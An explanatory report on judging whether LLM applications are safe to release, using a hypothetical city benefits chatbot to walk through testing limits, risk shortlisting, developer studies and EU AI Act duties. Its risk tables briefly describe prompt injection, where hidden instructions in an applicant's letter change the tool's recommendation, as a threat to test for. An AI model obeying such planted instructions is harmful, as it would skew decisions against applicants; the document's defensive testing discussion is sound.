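# Deploying large language models: how developers judge whether an application is safe enough to release when there is no standard test

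## Language model applications and the people who answer for them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the network on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. Further training makes the model follow instructions and hold a conversation. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this cycle checks whether the answer is true, so a fluent reply can still be wrong.

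Most organisations release a language model as part of an application, a product that also includes the instructions, documents, filters, connected tools and user interface that a developer builds around the model. Someone must decide whether the application is safe enough for the people who will depend on it, and there is no agreed laboratory test for this as there is for a child's car seat. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), rules out a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis application needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service. Under these guidelines, each organisation must determine its own baseline.

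### A benefits chatbot and its parts

A hypothetical city wants a chatbot for its benefits office, which expects 20,000 conversations a month. The city is considering two versions. Version A explains the rules to residents, such as who can claim help with rent, which documents to bring and when the deadline falls. Version B is for officials. When an official opens an applicant's file, the application recommends whether the applicant is eligible, and the official decides.

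Suppose a resident asks Version A, "I lost my job last week, can I still get help with rent?" An input filter screens the message first and might remove an identity number pasted in by mistake. A retrieval component then searches the city's knowledge base, a store of leaflets and regulations, for passages about rent support. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application combines those passages with the resident's question and the system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions that set the chatbot's tone and limits, such as "discuss only this city's benefits". The model receives all of this as text and generates a reply. An output filter checks the reply for personal data or forbidden content, and the interface displays what is left. Guardrails are filters or rules, like these two filters, that block or change inputs or outputs while the application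 runs.

Version B also needs connected tools. A tool is an ordinary program that the application runs when the model produces a request in a set format. One tool might fetch the applicant's income records, and another might write the recommendation into the case file. These tools carry different safety risks, since a faulty request can expose data through the first or alter an official record through the second.

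The two versions could share a model and a rulebook and still pose quite different dangers, because they differ in their context of use, meaning who uses the application, for what task, with what consequences and under whose supervision. In Version A, an out-of-date leaflet in the knowledge base is a hazard, or possible source of injury. The harm is the injury itself, such as a family never applying for money it was due. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. No official reads Version A's replies before the resident does, and the city's files have no record of a family that never applies. Version B puts an official between the output and the applicant, which helps only as long as the official actually checks the output. The number of conversations also matters, because if one in a thousand goes badly wrong, that affects twenty people a month.

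*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This depends on how people deploy and use the system as well as on its technical properties. The definition excludes intentional harm, but a benefits office with a chatbot has to consider that too, because sooner or later somebody will try to trick the chatbot into revealing a neighbour's claim.

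### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A conventional benefits calculator is easy to test. The tester enters an income, a rent and a household size, works out the correct award by hand, and checks that the program returns the same figure. The correct award is the test oracle, the testers' term for whatever separates a pass from a failure. The program returns the same figure each time it is given the same inputs, so the test result holds until somebody changes the code.

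Version A provides no such assurance, because residents can type anything, with any spelling, and ask follow-up questions that depend on earlier ones. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article on testing software that contains language models, describes the models as extraordinarily sensitive to phrasing and their failures as sparse and subtle, so that real confidence often requires testing millions of inputs. The benefits chatbot, at 20,000 a month, would take more than four years to handle a million conversations.

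A language model may also give different answers to the same question, because the software that picks each token usually does so partly at random. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but outputs may still vary because of differences in implementation and hardware, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing research. Processors that add the same numbers in a different order round them slightly differently, which is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. One correct reply is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct. IMDA advises running tests several times, at least on a representative subset, and warns that results that vary widely between runs may not support confident conclusions.

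Marking the answers is harder still. "You have 28 days to appeal" and "Send your appeal within four weeks" mean the same thing but share few words. "You have 38 days to appeal" differs from the first by a single character but could cause a resident to miss the deadline and lose the claim. A program that compares text with a reference answer will get both cases wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on evaluating these applications, notes that judgements of quality often depend on the user's goals, the conventions of the field and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. It also notes that providers frequently update their models, sometimes without explicit version numbers. After testing, an application can therefore start failing questions it used to pass, even though nobody at the city has changed it.

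Connecting the parts creates further problems. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) lists retrieval, tools and multi-turn conversations as sources of complexity that traditional software mostly lacks. Ordinary testing is still useful, though in a smaller role, because the login page, the database query and the code that masks identity numbers remain conventional software. IMDA presents its safety tests as an addition to the usual unit, integration and system tests.

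For everything else, testers mostly rely on two methods, benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. IMDA likens it to an exam with an answer sheet. When answers are open-ended, a separate language model or classifier, called an automated judge, often scores them. The result may be a safety score, which is the share of test prompts that receive an acceptable answer. Red teaming is less structured. People or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, to find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

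Testers can apply either method to the whole application from outside, called an output test, or to one part, such as retrieval or a filter, called a component test. Component tests are useful even when output results are good. IMDA gives the example of an application that happens to answer correctly even though its retrieval step fetched irrelevant documents. That application may get the next question wrong.

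### Who can see and change what

Several parties shape the benefits chatbot or are affected by it, and none has complete information about it. The table describes a common arrangement, in which the city hires a software firm, which rents access to a model.

| Party | In the benefits example | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trains and hosts the model | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results; some of the traffic, depending on the contract | The model, its built-in refusals, the date on which an old version disappears |
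| Application developer | The software firm | System prompt, documents, filters, tool connections, test logs | Everything around the model, and the choice of model |
| Deploying organisation | The city's benefits office | Complaints, appeals, case outcomes, how staff really work | The purpose, who gets access, human review, whether to release or switch off |
| User | A resident (Version A) or an official (Version B) | The reply on the screen and any sources shown with it | The wording of the question; whether to rely on the answer |
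| Affected third party | A resident's family (Version A) or the applicant (Version B) | Often only the eventual decision | Nothing in the application; a complaint or appeal at most |

In Version A, the person claiming benefits is the user, who reads the reply and can rephrase the question or telephone the office. In Version B, the official is the user, and the claimant may never learn that a language model was used in the case.

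One organisation can hold several roles at once. A city whose own programmers build the application is both developer and deployer. If it also downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the maker has published, and runs it on its own servers, no supplier can alter the model without the city's knowledge. Legal texts tend to use two broader terms, "provider" for whoever supplies a model or AI system and "deployer" for whoever puts it to use, and the law may give the two different duties. The software firm in the example can be both a provider and another provider's customer.

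In the common arrangement, the city answers to residents for a system built around a model it cannot inspect. The software firm can inspect little more of the model, and the model provider rarely learns that a family missed its rent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring. The report draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It is therefore good evidence of what people in the field find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often the missing information leads to harm.

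### Wide use, few settled tests

Organisations are adopting AI despite these problems. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that the share of businesses with ten or more employees using at least one AI technology rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. Language models were the most common type, at 18%. In the United States, the Census Bureau's survey of employers showed AI use rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to figures tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied.

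These figures record whether a firm uses AI at all, so a firm may count as a user if one employee drafts letters with a free chatbot. Only 10% of the British adopters told the ONS that they used AI extensively. Customer service chatbots are closer to the applications this report discusses, and in the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 21% of large businesses that handle digitised data reported using AI for them. In the same survey, 17% of the businesses that used AI had no policy for it.

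Methods for judging such products have moved more slowly. In 2024 Anwar and colleagues wrote that the technical tools needed to assure safety were lacking. Tools have since appeared, but much of the work behind them concerns models on their own. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot prompted by that complaint. The foundation, a Singapore body that develops open-source testing software, matched 17 organisations deploying applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Rao and colleagues found that evaluation before release was common by 2026, but mostly in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They called best practices, validated methods and even shared terminology for monitoring after release "nascent". Formal standards could eventually narrow the gap. In the European Union, those who follow a harmonised standard, a type of European technical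 standard, gain a legal presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard.

For now, the city has to set its own threshold, which is the score an application must reach to pass. Ideally, the team should set it before testing, so that the results can't influence the choice. Some failures are too serious to average with other results. If Version A shows a resident another person's claim, a score of 99% on everything else doesn't make up for it. The team can make that kind of failure a hard gate, so that a single case in testing blocks release until developers fix the problem. A named person at the city should have to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

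A release decision follows roughly these steps. The team works out what could go wrong in this particular use, reads the law that applies to it, and sets the threshold and the hard gates. It tests the whole application, traces failures to the parts that caused them, adds or repairs safeguards, and tests again. Someone with the authority to refuse weighs the remaining risk and approves, restricts or stops the release. If the application goes live, the team monitors it and returns to an earlier step when there is a new model version or a serious complaint.

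## Identifying what can go wrong in a particular use

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,863 distinct risks collected from the documents developers publish with their AI models. No benefits office could test for all of them, and some, such as a bias towards female anime characters, have little to do with benefits. The office's team has to start from a description of the use, such as "residents ask about rent support and nobody checks the replies", and choose a handful of risks worth testing for.

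### Two routes to a shortlist

IMDA released version 1.0 of its voluntary Starter Kit in January 2026 and calls it a first step towards codifying standards for AI testing. IMDA compiled it from the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, comments from more than 60 companies, workshops, and advice from Singapore's cyber security and government technology agencies. The kit reflects what practitioners find workable, which is weaker evidence than an experiment showing that teams using it miss fewer risks would be.

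The kit concentrates on the five risks that IMDA considers most common for enterprises:

- Hallucination and inaccuracy: the application gives wrong or invented answers, about the world or about a particular document.
- Bias in decision making: its recommendations are systematically unfair to certain groups or organisations.
- Undesirable content: it produces text that is toxic, illegal or against the organisation's own policies.
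- Data leakage: it reveals sensitive information.
- Vulnerability to adversarial prompts: users or documents can override its safety mechanisms with specially written text.

IMDA describes two ways to decide which risks matter for a given application. In "structured down-selection", the team starts with a comprehensive risk framework, often one that maps onto regulations, and rates each risk in it for the application. In the "bottom-up approach", the team sets frameworks aside at first and asks what matters to the deploying organisation and the people affected. IMDA finds structured down-selection more reassuring when the stakes are high. The bottom-up approach is often faster, but the team may have to justify its choices later.

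A team can combine a framework with what front-desk staff know, and the benefits office probably should. A framework will list inaccuracy as a risk, but the team needs someone from the front desk to point out that the appeal deadline is the one thing a chatbot must never get wrong. Once the team has a list of risks from the staff, it can check the framework for any they have never had to deal with, such as hidden instructions in an uploaded document.

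IMDA illustrates the process with a medical chatbot for staff. The team first lists the chatbot's common uses, which are summarising a patient's history and advising on triage (how urgently a patient needs care). It then checks the five risks against each use. The chatbot might omit a key fact from a summary or invent a condition. When advising on triage, it might misread symptoms or systematically recommend a lower level of care for some demographic groups. Finally, the team decides whether each risk is material. IMDA's usual test is whether a bad output would have legal or reputational consequences. IMDA also lists effects on physical or psychological safety, life opportunities, the fabric of society and national security.

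In this example, IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts could be less of a concern because only staff use the chatbot. That assumption is risky because hospital staff can be curious about a neighbour's records. Natanzi and Tang (2026) also point out, in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, that a retrieval system can give users documents they have no right to see even if the underlying model is safe. IMDA does recommend a small set of leakage tests for internal applications as a basic precaution.

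A team that wants finer grades than "material" or "not material" can rate severity and likelihood separately. IMDA's severity factors are:

- whether the field is high-stakes, with extra weight for emergencies such as suicide or abuse
- who bears the consequences, including people who never use the application, and whether they are vulnerable
- whether the public can reach the application
- whether it connects to other systems, so that one successful attack could spread

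The likelihood of failure depends partly on human oversight and on whether there are too many outputs to review properly. Open-ended input and complex tasks make failures more likely. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also makes them more likely because it can weaken the model's built-in safeguards. The model developer's own test results are also evidence of how likely failures are.

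These factors have no set weights, so two careful teams could rank the same risks differently. Still, using them forces a team to be specific. CREX, a start-up whose platform turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into carbon reports, told IMDA that it had not known where to begin. It worked from its usage scenarios and decided that its main risk was wrong emissions figures. It also listed leaks of clients' data and attempts to get the system to report zero emissions, a risk that a general list of AI dangers would be unlikely to include.

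### Risk Cards

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to record such findings for the next team. The paper identified a gap between taxonomies of harm and model cards. Taxonomies cover the whole field but are too broad to show which harms matter for a particular deployment. Model cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its training, intended uses and limitations, are too narrow, because each covers only one model and many risks recur across models.

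A Risk Card names and defines a single risk, places it in existing taxonomies, and cites evidence or a realistic scenario of harm. It states which groups of people could suffer which kinds of harm. It also states what has to happen before the harm occurs, since many bad outputs hurt nobody until someone acts on them. The card includes sample prompts and real outputs to show what the failure looks like.

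A card for Version A might be called "outdated deadline" and pair claimants with "service or benefit loss", a category in one of the taxonomies the researchers use. The harm would require three conditions: the knowledge base still holds last year's leaflet, a resident asks about appeals, and the resident relies on the answer without telephoning the office. Each condition suggests a remedy that the word "inaccuracy" alone would not.

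Derczynski and colleagues advise card writers not to name the model that produced the sample output, because models change quickly. A card can therefore show that a failure is possible, but it gives little information about how often a current model fails that way. The city would still have to run the sample prompts on its own chatbot.

### Does safety belong to the model or to the use?

Both the Starter Kit and Risk Cards assume that a team has to examine each use separately. If safety were a property of models, the benefits office could simply buy a safe one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that it could not, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

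1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it. An email with an urgent deadline and a link may be marketing or phishing, depending on the page behind the link.
2. The model has no access to that context. A fraudster can request the email without mentioning the page.
3. A model that must decide from the request alone will therefore refuse some harmless requests and fulfil some harmful ones. To be certain of never writing a phishing email, it would have to stop writing emails.
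4. Defences against misuse must therefore sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and blocklists of web addresses are examples.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, safety questions make no sense without a specified context. The exceptions include child sexual abuse images, which are harmful however they are used, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and adversarial inputs. They exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense.

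That last concession matters for the benefits chatbot, because its most obvious failure is wrong advice to an honest resident. The case for testing it in its setting therefore needs other support, and some comes from safety engineers, who have long judged products where people use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot needs limits on how hard it touches frail residents, while in a factory the main safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach. They call assessing a system in a particular setting "downstream" safety, and work on the general capabilities of models "upstream" safety.

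*Walking a Tightrope* (Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues, 2023) tested five language models on six sets of legal and medical tasks and scored the outputs with two general-purpose safety metrics. Every score was above 0.94 out of 1. When the researchers read the outputs, they found a clear mismatch between what the metrics measured and what would count as safe in law or medicine. Such a metric would not catch a courteous answer with the wrong dose, because the answer contains nothing offensive. The models are now old, but a better model would not fix the problem, which lies in the metrics.

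Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety work makes sense at the level of the model and some at that of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The strongest reason to work on the model itself is that some dangers are present in every product built on it. If benefits offices in 500 cities rent the same model, its provider can test once whether it will produce abuse material or reproduce personal data from its training. Otherwise each office must run its own tests, with less expertise and no way to fix the problems it finds.

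Even for these dangers, a single layer of protection may not be enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, calls for hard limits on some behaviours, spread across the training data, the model and the surrounding system because each layer fails in a different way. Upstream testing also becomes difficult when the harm depends on the use. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor for cars that could be fitted to each wheel, to the rear axle or in some mixture of the two. Analysing the motor on its own meant working through every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has vastly more possible uses than a motor, so analysing it on its own would be harder still.

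The claim that the model lacks context is also open to challenge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving the model context through hard-to-fake checks on a user's identity or institutional affiliation. The proposal would suit Version B, where the application already identifies the official who has logged in. But the login is part of the city's system, so safety would depend on more than the model even if the checks worked.

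A team drawing up a shortlist can ask whether an output would be just as harmful coming from anyone else's application. If so, the team can start from the provider's test results and run a small check of its own, or a larger one if anyone has fine-tuned the model since those tests. A wrong appeal deadline harms only people who have an appeal to lose, so the city has to test for it itself.

### What developers overlook

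All of this depends on the team thinking of the right risks, and the evidence on that is discouraging, though much of it is weak. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies therefore provide much better evidence of what developers say than of what would help them notice more risks. One recurring complaint was that tools and guidelines did not fit specific applications.

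The risks developers notice seem to depend on what could make their product fail. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents, which are applications that use tools and take several steps on their own. Each developer ranked five risks they had rated as relevant to their product, then mapped the causes and consequences of one their team had tried to reduce. Nineteen raised inaccurate output, and fourteen worried about leaks of company secrets or personal data, but developers generally gave users' privacy and job losses lower priority than the product's success. Fifteen described risks they felt were another team's responsibility, and one called regulatory concerns "not really my concern". All 35 worked for one company and had already dealt with risks in their products, so developers without that experience may well notice less.

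Model cards from a much larger group of developers show a similar pattern. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined about 461,000 cards posted as of July 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. Nearly 53,000 still contained the unfilled template. They then compared the risks developers mentioned with 869 harmful events in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports.

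| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The gap for malicious use is large enough to matter, but these figures are a poor guide to how often each harm happens. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a family missing a rent payment after bad advice. The cards also describe models, and a model's makers may not know that a benefits office will use it. A team building an application knows its users, so it has less excuse for overlooking likely harms.

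### Whether checklists and prompting tools help

A checklist only helps if people use it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates and training for "responsible AI" (RAI). Project teams largely ignored the templates. One team filled them in afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

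Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, who assessed their own projects against two fairness goals. For the first goal, participants worked without help and listed about 1.3 to 1.5 harms on average. For the second, they read stories written by a language model about harms their project might cause. The researchers randomly gave some participants generic stories and others vivid, surprising ones. On this second task, the vivid group listed an average of 2.31 harms and the generic group 1.31. The vivid group also added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 for the generic group. Practice might explain some of the improvement between tasks, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, since both did the tasks in the same order.

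In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether a tool that helps developers anticipate harms still has an effect after they stop using it. The tool reads the instructions that a developer is writing for a language model, shows related news incidents, and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. Forty-two people who build prototypes with language models first listed harms unaided for an email summariser. They then practised on another application with Farsight, a lighter version of it or a written guide, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they listed harms unaided for an article summariser. On average, Farsight users listed 2.42 more harms than they had the first time, users of the lighter version 3.00 more, and users of the written guide 0.14 fewer.

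A longer list of harms is only useful if it includes the important ones, and none of the tools raised the average likelihood or severity of the harms listed. The seven raters all had experience with responsible AI but hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues included no domain experts or affected people among the raters. Prompting tools therefore look useful for making a list longer and more varied, but people who know the setting, such as caseworkers and claimants, are probably needed to rank the harms.

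### A first risk table for the benefits chatbot

The table applies these ideas to the hypothetical city. The ratings are guesses made before any testing, and the team should expect to change them.

| Version | What could go wrong | Who is harmed | Severity | Likelihood | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The chatbot gives an old deadline or a wrong eligibility rule | Residents who lose or never claim money | High | High: open questions, no human check | Test first, in depth |
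| A | A resident mentions suicide or abuse and gets a routine reply about rent | A resident in crisis | High | Low, but certain to come up eventually | Test; hard gate |
| A | The chatbot reveals another person's claim | The other claimant | High | Low: no connection to case files | Small test; hard gate |
| A | A prankster gets it to produce insults | Mainly the city's reputation | Low | High: open to the public | Short test; use the provider's results |
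| B | The application misreads income records and recommends refusal | An eligible applicant | High | Medium: an official decides, but may be rushed | Test first, in depth |
| B | It recommends refusal more often for some groups with the same circumstances | Applicants in those groups | High | Unknown | Test first, in depth |
| B | An official uses it to look up someone outside their caseload | The person in the file | High | Medium: the tool can fetch income records | Test access permissions |
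| B | Hidden instructions in an applicant's letter change the recommendation | Other applicants and the public purse | Medium | Low to medium | Test with planted letters |

The team could easily miss the risks in the last two rows if it assumed that a tool for staff needs little protection. The insults are likely and would embarrass the city, but they rank low because they would not cause anyone to lose a home. The team may also be legally required to run tests that these ratings alone would not require, especially for Version B, which helps decide who receives public money.

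## What laws and regulators require of a particular use

Lawmakers and regulators mostly base legal duties on what an application is for. If one company rents the same language model to the city's benefits office, a bank, a hospital and a business that sells AI companions, the four customers therefore have different duties. The benefits office also has different duties for each of the two versions of its application.

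### Four levels of risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities.
- High risk: the Act allows the system but sets requirements for its design, testing, documentation and oversight.
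- Limited risk: the main duty is openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds very little.

These levels can overlap, since users of a high-risk chatbot must also be told that it is a chatbot. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever their customers build.

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is to be a product that needs outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. The second is to have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Being used in one of these areas isn't enough. In education, for example, the list includes deciding admissions and marking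 students' work, but not helping a school with its timetable.

### Why Version B is probably high-risk

If the city is in the EU, the entry to check is point 5(a) of Annex III. It covers AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services. It also covers AI for granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the entry in enough detail to check Version B against it:

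1. The city is a public authority. Outsourcing the work to a private firm would not take the system outside the entry.
2. Housing benefits count as essential. Tax remission does not, so a tool that assessed only tax relief would fall outside.
3. Version B evaluates individual applicants. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is nearly identical: it analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler.
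4. An official takes the final decision, but this does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway, so a provider can't escape the category just by adding a person.

Systems on the list are exempt if they do not materially influence decisions. The provider has to show that its system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Version B doesn't fit any of these. Under the Commission's interpretation, a tool that makes a specific recommendation on a case does more than prepare for the assessment.

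A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or economic situation. Version B uses income records to assess claims, so it may well count as profiling too.

Most of the duties might not apply to a more limited tool for the same officials. The table gives the Commission's draft view of several such tools, any of which could run on the model the city already rents.

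| What the tool does for an official | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant a benefit | High-risk |
| Answers legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
| Flags applications that may be fraudulent, for an official to investigate | High-risk |
| Points to relevant laws and internal guidelines without analysing the case | Could be exempt |
| Supplies a fact from the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt if the official reviews the information |
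| Summarises medical reports | Exempt if the official reviews the relevant information |
| Translates an application | Exempt |
| Suggests which official should handle an application | Outside point 5(a) |

The city could therefore remove the recommendation from Version B and have it display the income figures beside the relevant rules. That might make the product better as well as less regulated. The exemption for summaries seems generous, though, because a summary that omits a key fact can sway a decision as much as a recommendation can, and a rushed official may never open the original report. The provider assesses for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but it must document that assessment before release and register the system in an EU database.

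### Why Version A probably is not

Version A doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility for the city, so it appears to fall outside point 5(a). None of the European Commission's examples matches it exactly. The closest, from the draft collection *Essential Services*, concerns lending. A system that helps people understand or complete a credit application is not high-risk if it plays no part in the lender's assessment, even if it tells applicants how particular answers might affect their chances.

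The city could still change that by adding features. Suppose the resident who lost a job last week asks about rent support, and the chatbot requests their income, rent and household size and replies, "You do not qualify." It has arguably evaluated a person's eligibility on behalf of a public authority. The lending example suggests otherwise, because the resident can still apply and an official will assess the claim afresh. But the Commission treats even an invitation to a health screening as high-risk when the system checks a person's eligibility before suggesting it. The safer design for Version A is to state the rule, link to the form and leave the decision to the office.

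Connecting the two versions would also be risky, because the European Commission would classify AI systems that work together as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If Version A summarised each conversation and Version B used the summary in making a recommendation, the city could no longer treat Version A as a separate, lightly regulated chatbot.

The European Commission lists chatbots that triage people contacting emergency mental health services as high-risk. Version A has a different purpose, and giving a crisis line's number to a resident who mentions suicide should not make it a triage service, though ranking such residents by urgency might.

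These conclusions are tentative because the guidelines are a draft and are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), a newsletter article, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even then, courts could interpret the Act differently.

### What the provider and the city must do

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must:

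- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable data and write technical documentation
- make the system keep logs
- give deployers usable instructions
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- monitor the system after release and report serious incidents

The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The provider of a benefits tool does the assessment itself, so nobody independent has to examine Version B before it reaches the benefits office.

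As the deployer, the city would have lighter duties. It would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee Version B, monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants it is being used. As a public body, the city would also have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

The risk management duty most closely resembles the work described in the previous section. The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the ones it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider the effects on children and, as appropriate,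 other vulnerable groups, and test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined beforehand.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

In the common arrangement, the software firm would be Version B's provider and the city its deployer. This can change, sometimes without anyone intending it. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the Act's current wording, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

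- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these, changing a system's purpose, is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the city buys a general office chatbot for drafting letters, and a manager tells staff to paste in applicants' income records and ask whether to approve the claim. The city has changed the chatbot's purpose without altering any code, and may now be the provider of a high-risk system. A city that commissions Version B and puts it into service under its own name may be the provider from the start.

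The original provider must then help the new one by sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The city could badly need this help, because it can't inspect the model itself. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The benefits office should therefore read the supplier's terms before expanding a tool's use, because such a clause could leave it with all of a provider's duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them.

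The provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies part of it, such as the model, must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

### Which duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. Its official date is 8 July 2026, when the two institutions signed it. Parliament had voted on 16 June and the Council had approved the text on 29 June, so accounts of its adoption give different dates. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. The timetable is now:

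- 2 February 2025: most of the bans began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the transparency duties began to apply.
- 2 December 2026: a new ban took effect on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III begin.
- 2 August 2028: the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin.

The transparency duties already affect Version A, so the chatbot must make clear to residents that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026), the core transparency duties apply regardless of when a system first reached the market.

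Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The new regulation delayed this duty until 2 December for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The delay did not extend to the other transparency duties, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These duties have little to do with accuracy. A chatbot that tells users it is AI meets the duty to identify itself even if it gives them last year's appeal deadline.

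The city has much longer to bring Version B into compliance. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the city launches Version B in early 2027 and doesn't change its design, it could run the application for more than three years before the high-risk duties apply. But few language model applications stay the same for that long, and replacing the underlying model could plausibly count as a significant change.

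### Was the delay justified?

The case for waiting is mostly practical. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council regulation, technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Without a delay, a provider in August 2026 would have had to prove "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed way to measure it, and then perhaps redo the work once a standard appeared. Larger companies could pay lawyers to guess what would be accepted, but a small firm building a tool for one city might abandon it.

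Critics of the delay have opposite complaints. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU postponed the requirements without fixing them. People who want stronger protection object to the wait. Applicants for benefits must wait another 16 months for safeguards that the Commission itself considers necessary because a faulty system could wrongly find them ineligible. For systems that public authorities already use, the wait could be four years.

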